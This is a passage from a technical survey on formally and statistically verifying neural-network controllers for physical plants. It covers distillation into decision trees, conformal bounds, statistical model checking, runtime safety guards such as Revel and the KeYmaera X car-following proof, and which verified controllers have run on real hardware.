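Naive interval arithmetic would ignore that both outputs depend on the same state, so it would find a difference even between identical controllers. Carrying linear formulas through both networks helps, but the formulas do not fully cancel when the networks have different weights, and the verifier may have to split the set of states many times.

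When the student is a decision tree, a verifier can compare it with the network one leaf at a time, checking whether the network takes the leaf's action everywhere in the leaf's box. Some checks will normally fail near the edges of the boxes, because a tree whose tests each compare one variable with a threshold can't follow a slanted boundary exactly. The closed-loop proof could still cover the network if it allowed either action wherever the two controllers might disagree, though each such region adds cases to the proof.

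Image-based teachers are harder to compare in this way. When the student takes position and speed as input but the teacher takes pixels, the check also needs an exact description of the image the camera would produce in each state. Geng and colleagues therefore considered the true difference between teacher and student impractical to compute for their image-based controllers. They suggest that solver-based comparison of networks might eventually allow the two to be compared exhaustively.

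### Bounding the difference from samples

Geng and colleagues instead estimated the difference statistically. Their teachers control a pendulum, a car in a valley and a cart-pole from images, and their students are small networks that read the true state. They divided the starting states into regions and could train a separate student for each region, using the distillation method that also limits the Lipschitz constant. A verifier then computed the reachable sets under each student.

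To find out how far the teacher might stray from these sets, they ran the teacher and the student from the same 60 random starts in each region. They scored each pair of runs by the largest distance between the two states at any step, and took the 58th smallest score as the bound. The score from a 61st start drawn from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among the 61 scores, so it is at most this bound with a probability of at least 58/61, or about 95%. This method, called conformal prediction, requires no assumptions about the networks or how the scores are distributed.

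The final step widens the student's reachable sets by the bound. Suppose the car must be at position 0.45 or beyond after 60 steps. If the lower end of the student's reachable set at that point is 0.52 and the bound is 0.05, widening moves the lower end to 0.47, so the region passes.

A second version instead measures the largest difference between the student's actions and the original network's, widens the student's possible actions by that amount at every step, and recomputes the reachable sets. These sets are usually looser because they must allow for the largest error at every step, in the worst direction.

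Geng and colleagues compared both versions with conformal prediction applied to the teacher alone. They counted a small cell of starting states as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all reached the goal. The table shows the share of truly safe cells that each method verified.

| Plant | Teacher tested alone | Distance bound, one student | Distance bound, several students | Action bound, one student | Action bound, several students |
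|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 66% | 47% | 79% | 6% | 41% |
| Car in a valley | 47% | 72% | 72% | 11% | 27% |
| Cart-pole | 67% | 72% | 75% | 66% | 72% |

Using several students helped most on the pendulum, where a single student was a poor copy of the original network over the whole set of starting states. At least 96% of the cells that each method labeled safe were truly safe, consistent with the 95% confidence level.

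The 95% applies to a new start drawn at random from the same distribution. It doesn't mean that the widened set contains every state the teacher can reach. Suppose 3% of the starts in a region send the teacher far from the student. The bound covers these starts only if they make up at least three of the 60 sampled starts, which happens about 27% of the time. The other 73% of the time, the widened set leaves out states that the teacher reaches. The paper's theorems are worded more strongly, as if the widened set contained the teacher's whole reachable set with 95% probability.

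The sampling distribution matters for the same reason. Geng and colleagues sampled starting states uniformly because they value the safety of every state equally. If a real machine usually starts in the corner of the region that contains the unsafe 3%, it could fail most of the time without contradicting the guarantee.

They also assume that each state always produces the same image, which rules out changes in lighting, for example. To test this assumption on the pendulum, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state before generating the image. The share of safe cells verified with the distance bound fell from 79% to 53%, but the method still declared almost no unsafe cells safe.

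Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez distil the policy together with a finite-state model of the plant in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) and *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023). Because the model has finitely many states, a model checker can analyze it with the distilled policy. They use samples to estimate how accurately the model predicts rewards and next states, and derive a limit on how far the model checker's results can differ from those in the original environment. The guarantee applies to the distilled policy in that environment, so it is useful if that policy replaces the teacher, but it does not cover the teacher.

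### Testing the teacher directly

The student may seem unnecessary if the final guarantee is statistical. In the drone study, for example, simulations put the networks' collision rate between about 0.1% and 0.3% with 95% confidence, enough to show that it is below 1%. The trees and the model checker add nothing to that conclusion, although they can help people examine how the drones decide.

Testing a network directly is also simple and needs only a simulator. If the network fails in more than 1% of random scenarios, the chance that it passes 459 independent tests is below 1%. Passing all of them therefore shows, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios lead to failure. The number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables.

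*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) used this kind of test, called statistical model checking, to assess and train neural policies. It first checked 25 published policies for simulated walking and hopping robots, at 99% confidence and with at most 1% of scenarios allowed to fail. Six passed the safety check. A single bad scenario can make a policy fail the check, so some of the other 19 may fail in less than 1% of scenarios.

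Their own method alternates between training and testing. When the policy fails in a test scenario, the method adds that scenario to the training set and trains the policy further. It stops when a policy passes, which requires well over 1,000 consecutive successes. One of the resulting policies controls a simulated humanoid, a task far beyond the closed-loop verifiers in the 2026 competition. Curcio and colleagues write that this humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate allows failure in up to 1% of scenarios.

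Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real*, extended the method to find a large region of starting states from which a policy is safe. They begin with a small region derived from a Lyapunov function and enlarge it as the policy passes tests on random starts and disturbances. The final regions were 6 times as large as mathematically certified ones for cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If size means volume, the cart-pole region is only about 1.6 times as wide along each of its four axes. The guarantees also differ because a mathematical certificate covers every start under its model, whereas a statistical one allows a small fraction to fail.

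In tests on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor, policies with larger verified regions performed better. No proof on a plant model can provide this evidence about the real machine, whether the proof is about a student or a teacher.

The first of two replies to the objection is that a proof about the student can get more out of the same samples. On all three plants in the experiments by Geng and colleagues, the distance bound with several students verified more of the safe cells than testing the teacher alone did. A likely reason is that 60 runs of the pendulum give one statistical result for a region 0.25 wide, while the reachable sets can distinguish between cells 0.01 wide inside it. But this requires a good student, and when a single student covered the whole pendulum task, testing the teacher alone verified more.

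The stronger reply is that testing can miss rare failures. It takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a controller fails in at most one in a million scenarios, and even that many would probably have missed the rarest failures in the *VESPA* study. A worst-case limit on the difference between student and teacher could rule out such failures under the plant model, while a conformal bound from 60 runs could not. None of the studies here has such a limit for a large network trained by reinforcement learning. Until engineers can compute one, they can claim only a statistical guarantee for the network itself, unless they add a guard that checks its actions while it runs.

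## When the distilled controller itself runs on the machine

If engineers run the student instead of the teacher, they no longer need to bound the difference between the two. The proof still depends on a plant model and usually assumes exact measurements, immediate actions and exact arithmetic. No real machine meets these assumptions, but a proof can cover many of the deviations if engineers can bound them in advance.

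### From the model to the machine

The simplest way to cover errors in the plant model is to treat them as a bounded disturbance, as with the difference between a student and its teacher. Under the student u = −0.7x, the interval from −1 to 1 stays invariant as long as the model is wrong by at most 0.5 in each step. Engineers can also leave a coefficient uncertain. If the plant's growth factor is between 1.1 and 1.3 instead of exactly 1.2, the next x is between 0.4x and 0.6x, so one stability proof covers every plant in that range. These bounds must come from measurements of the real machine, and the proof can't show that they are wide enough.

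Sensor noise has a similar effect. If the measured x can be wrong by 0.1, the student's action is wrong by at most 0.07, so x still ends up close to zero. In a decision tree, however, a small measurement error can select the wrong leaf. With the same noise, the tree that outputs 0.6 when x ≤ 0 and −0.6 otherwise may take either action when x is within 0.1 of zero. The verifier therefore has to follow both actions, and the invariant interval grows from ±0.6 to ±0.72.

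Delay can be more harmful. Suppose the controller acts on the previous x instead of the current one. The student u = −0.7x still stabilizes the plant, but x oscillates, and its swings shrink by about 16% per step. The controller u = −1.2x, which brings x to zero in one step when there is no delay, becomes unstable, and its swings grow by about 10% per step. A verifier can handle a fixed delay exactly by including the previous measurement in the state, though this adds a variable.

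Some controllers need quantities that no sensor measures directly, so software has to estimate them. For example, it might calculate a pole's angular speed from two angles measured 0.02 seconds apart. If each angle can be wrong by 0.001 radians, noise alone can make the estimated speed wrong by 0.1 radians per second. Engineers can treat a bounded estimation error like sensor noise, and Marzari and colleagues note that the sets of inputs in robustness checks often represent both kinds of error. If no useful bound exists, the verifier has to include the estimator and its memory in the closed loop.

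A proof can exactly represent limits on the size of an action, because clipping is piecewise-affine. Representing a limit on an actuator's speed requires adding its current position to the state.

Compiled code also rounds numbers. If the code rounds each action to eight binary places, the action changes by at most 1/512, or about 0.002, and x ends up within 0.004 of zero. In some integer formats, a result that is too large overflows and wraps round to a large value of the opposite sign, so engineers have to prove that this never happens. Ordinary decision trees with fixed actions are easier in this respect, because they only compare stored numbers. If the verifier uses the same stored thresholds and measurements as the compiled code, the comparisons introduce no further rounding.

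After a controller is retrained, the old proof still holds only if the new controller's actions stay within the proof's margin for action errors. Otherwise, engineers need a new proof, which may be quick to produce for a small tree but is impractical for a large network that changes often. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for hotel cooling that retrains every night, with up to 10,000 updates. Every version of the network is subject to the same fixed rules. One rule limits changes in a valve's opening to 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a closed valve takes at least 50 minutes to open fully. Retraining can't weaken these rules because they aren't learned. However, the rules can't be used to prove anything about room temperature, since they don't include a model of the building.

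### Guarding a network while it runs

A runtime guard can keep a safety proof valid even when the network changes. If an action could take the machine out of an invariant set, the guard uses the action of a proven fallback controller instead, as the guard of Zhu and colleagues does.

If the plant model includes disturbances, engineers have to prove that the fallback keeps the state in the set under the worst of them, and the guard has to check that every state that could follow the network's action is in the set. The next state is then in the set whether or not the guard overrides the network. This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the network can be any size.

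Suppose the set is the interval from −1 to 1, the fallback is u = −0.7x and the disturbance is at most 0.1. At x = 0.9, the guard must keep 1.2x + u between −0.9 and 0.9, so it accepts any action from −1.98 to −0.18. The guard relies on the model, the measurements and the computer's arithmetic, just as a proof about a student does. If an unexpectedly large disturbance pushes x outside the set, the guard may have no action it can prove safe.

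Frequent overrides can reduce performance because the fallback is usually cruder than the network. Suppose the reward is highest at x = 1.05, and the network always chooses the action that leads there. The guard rejects each of these actions, and the fallback brings x close to zero. A guard that chose the acceptable action nearest to the network's choice would have kept x near 0.9, which is also safe and where the reward might be much higher.

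The guard must also finish its calculation before the next action is due. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a guard for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. While the car drives, the guard computes reachable sets for steering commands from several controllers, including a network trained by imitation. The model of the car includes intervals for uncertainty and disturbances. Marzari and colleagues note that similar guards have mostly been limited to small tasks with discrete states, so the F1/10 and the continuous plants of Zhu and colleagues are more demanding tests.

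A guarded network still has to run at every step, which may take too much computation for a small onboard computer. In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) avoid this by using a distilled tree to design a new controller in advance. In their example, a network learns to drive a taxi around a grid and collect passengers, and a decision tree imitates it. A synthesis algorithm then builds a controller that must meet a fixed rule, such as visiting a petrol station at regular intervals. Among controllers that meet the rule, the algorithm favours those that agree with the tree. If the tree copies the network poorly, the controller may collect fewer passengers, but it still can't break the rule under the plant model. The method assumes a plant with finitely many states, and the taxi experiments are simulations.

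### Revel: improving the guard during training

A fixed fallback can be too cautious, and its invariant set limits the network's exploration during training. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with Revel, which improves the network and its fallback together. Revel extends PROPEL, which alternates between training a network and fitting a program to it.

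Revel starts with a hand-written fallback and its safety proof. In each round, it takes three steps:

1. It trains a network to imitate the fallback.
2. It improves the network by reinforcement learning while a guard checks every action.
3. It fits a new fallback to the guarded network and computes a new invariant set.

The method never has to verify the network, which matters because Anderson and colleagues found that verifiers of the time could not prove any of their networks safe within half an hour.

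The fallback is a piecewise-linear controller. To match the network more closely, Revel splits one of the controller's regions in two and fits a separate linear formula to each part. It keeps the split if the new controller is closer to the guarded network.

Ordinary fitting could produce an unsafe formula, so Revel restricts the coefficients to a range it has verified. On the one-line plant without disturbances, for example, u = −kx keeps x between −1 and 1 for any k from 0.2 to 2.2. If the network behaves like u = −0.1x, fitting moves k towards 0.1, but Revel must keep k at 0.2 or above. Revel verifies only a small range around the current coefficients and recomputes this range as fitting proceeds.

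Anderson and colleagues derived a bound on the average performance loss that is the same as PROPEL's except for an extra term proportional to the highest probability that the guard overrides the network. Overrides slow learning because the outcome then depends on the fallback's action, so it gives little information about whether the network's own choice was good.

Revel was tested on ten simulated tasks. Two other learning methods, an ordinary one and one designed for safe exploration, each broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten. On a pendulum task, the safe-exploration method averaged 9,906 violations per run. Revel performed about as well as or better than the ordinary method on seven tasks. It outperformed training with a fixed guard on four, by a wide margin on two.

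One task was to follow another car as closely as possible. The controller with the fixed guard slowed early, whereas Revel's got closer before braking and still avoided a crash. In an obstacle task, the path bent sharply where the fixed guard intervened, while Revel's path was smooth.

Revel needs much more computation. On eight of the ten tasks, updating the fallback took an average of 87% of the training time, and the longest run took more than seven hours. The guarantee also depends on hand-made models of the worst case. Where the plant equations contained sines or cosines, Anderson and colleagues bounded them above and below with piecewise-linear functions. These bounds account for the error in approximating the equations, but not for errors in the equations themselves.

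### Proving a set of actions safe

Engineers can also prove that a set of actions is safe, then check that the network always chooses from that set. This requires a plant model but no distilled copy of the network. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used this approach in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* for a car following another on a single-lane road. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.

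The proof shows that the cars never collide, however long the trip, if the controlled car starts far enough behind the other car and always chooses an allowed action. The other car can accelerate or brake in any way within its physical limits. The controlled car's braking force can vary as long as it stays above a minimum, and its controller can act at irregular times as long as it acts at least once every T seconds.

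An action is allowed if it leaves the controlled car able to stop in time when the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. Suppose both cars are 5 metres long and travelling at 20 metres per second. The controlled car can always brake at 4 metres per second squared, the car ahead can brake at up to 5, and the controller acts at least once a second. The car ahead can stop in as little as 40 metres.

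| Action until the next decision | Distance the controlled car needs to stop | Required distance to the car ahead, front to front |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 50 m | more than 15 m |
| Keep the same speed | 70 m | more than 35 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 100.6 m | more than 65.6 m |

For example, the network must choose to brake at a distance of 30 metres. A verifier can check this condition for every state in the invariant set. Each check involves a single decision, so the calculation includes the network only once, however long the trip. The condition contains squares of speeds, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, a network verifier that can handle polynomials.

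Both trained networks failed the check. For the first, NCubeV took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions containing unsafe decisions. Simulations starting from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

The second network had two layers of 16 neurons and was trained with more emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions. As with the cart-pole trees in *VESPA*, good test results did not mean the controller was safe.

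The same condition can serve as a guard for a network that fails the check. Prebet and colleagues tested one guard that replaces unsafe actions with a fallback and another that picks the safe action the network ranks highest. In 1,000 runs in which the car ahead braked hard, the first network crashed 99.6% of the time on its own and never with either guard. Its average reward also rose from 5.4 to 16.5, so overriding a bad enough network can improve performance. The first guard is based on VeriPhy, a tool that can generate executable code whose machine arithmetic is proven correct, but the experiments used a Python version without that guarantee.

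The study also shows how easily a simulated machine can differ from the one assumed in a proof. In the simulator's original set-up, "brake" lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained their networks to control acceleration directly.

Even then, the car crashed 181 times in simulated normal traffic despite making an emergency stop, which was proved safe. The simulator's time step caused these crashes. If a simulator moves a car at its old speed for 0.1 seconds before updating the speed, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second takes 41 metres to stop instead of 40. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it takes 40.1 metres. Smaller steps eliminated these crashes, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network's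 decisions remained.

### What has run on real machines

*Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) describes a rare case in which researchers both verified a controller and ran it on hardware, although they trained it directly rather than distilling it. They trained neural networks to steer an F1/10 car through right-angle turns in a hallway. The networks had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons, and their only input was LiDAR, which measures the distance to the walls along a fan of laser rays.

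The property to verify was that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway. The verifier could handle about 40 rays, while a full scan has 1,081. The network took about 10% of the verification time. Modelling the car and its measurements was harder, because a small change in the car's position or heading can change which wall a ray hits.

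In a real hallway with reflective surfaces covered, the verified networks drove safely about 90% of the time, and remaining LiDAR faults caused the crashes. With the surfaces uncovered, reflected rays gave false distances more often, and the car crashed more often. The proof's model of the sensor did not include such faults, so the crashes don't contradict the proof. They do show that a proof about the exact network running on the machine can still leave out a common cause of failure.

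*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) extends the proof to noisy LiDAR. It adds a noise model learned from real scans and a filter that cleans the measurements before they reach one of the earlier controllers. With both included, a verifier proved that the car completes the turn safely from a similar starting range. The proof covers real faults only as far as the noise model reproduces them.

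In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) distilled a building's climate controller into a decision tree. The teacher tries random sequences of temperature settings in a learned model of the building, so it can choose different settings under the same conditions. At one moment in a test, 15 °C and 22 °C each had more than a 10% chance of being chosen. The tree learns the setting that the teacher chooses most often. Finding that setting took about half a second for each set of conditions, so covering even a coarse grid of conditions would have taken 444 hours. An and colleagues therefore sampled conditions close to those in historical data.

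An and colleagues then checked whether the tree follows two rules for every possible input. It must choose a setting below the room temperature when the room is too warm, and above it when the room is too cold. The algorithm corrects any leaf that breaks a rule. Following these rules doesn't guarantee that the room becomes comfortable, so they separately estimated the probability that it stays comfortable. They report that the tree needed 1,127 times less computation than the best earlier method, which would help it run on a small device. Their experiments used a simulated building.

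The table separates what ran on a real machine from what was tested in simulation.

| Study | Controller | Where it ran | What the proof covers | Distilled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | small networks | real car | the networks, with a model of the car and LiDAR | no |
| An and colleagues | decision tree | simulated building | two rules for the tree's output | yes |
| Anderson and colleagues | guarded network | simulation | the fallback and guard | the fallback |
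| Prebet and colleagues | guarded network | simulated road | the set of allowed actions | no |
| Ali and colleagues | network with fixed limits | hotel, advice only | nothing | no |
| Xing and colleagues | network | tokamak | nothing | no |

The hotel network produced recommendations for 104 cooling units, but they were never carried out, so Ali and colleagues make no claim about the network's effect on comfort or energy use.

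Readable controllers are common on real machines, but engineers usually write them by hand. The price-threshold rule for wind farms is one example. The distilled wind-farm models ran only in simulation, as did VIPER's trees and the racing programs.

A brief search of preprints found no distilled and verified controller that has run on a tokamak, particle accelerator or similar machine, but the search was too limited to rule one out. The simple controllers that Xing and colleagues list for tokamaks come from classical control engineering. Most of these tokamaks use PID controllers or close variants, and some also use controllers computed from a plant model.

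The 1,024-neuron network that Xing and colleagues ran on EXL-50U has nearly 200,000 weights between its hidden layers, while the F1/10 verifier handled networks with about 250 neurons. Reliable vertical control matters on this tokamak. In one series of 251 discharges, 38% ended in a disruption, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those. Xing and colleagues also describe correcting the network's output based on accumulated position error, to compensate for errors in the plant model. A closed-loop proof would have to treat that accumulated error as another state variable, even if a small student replaced the network.
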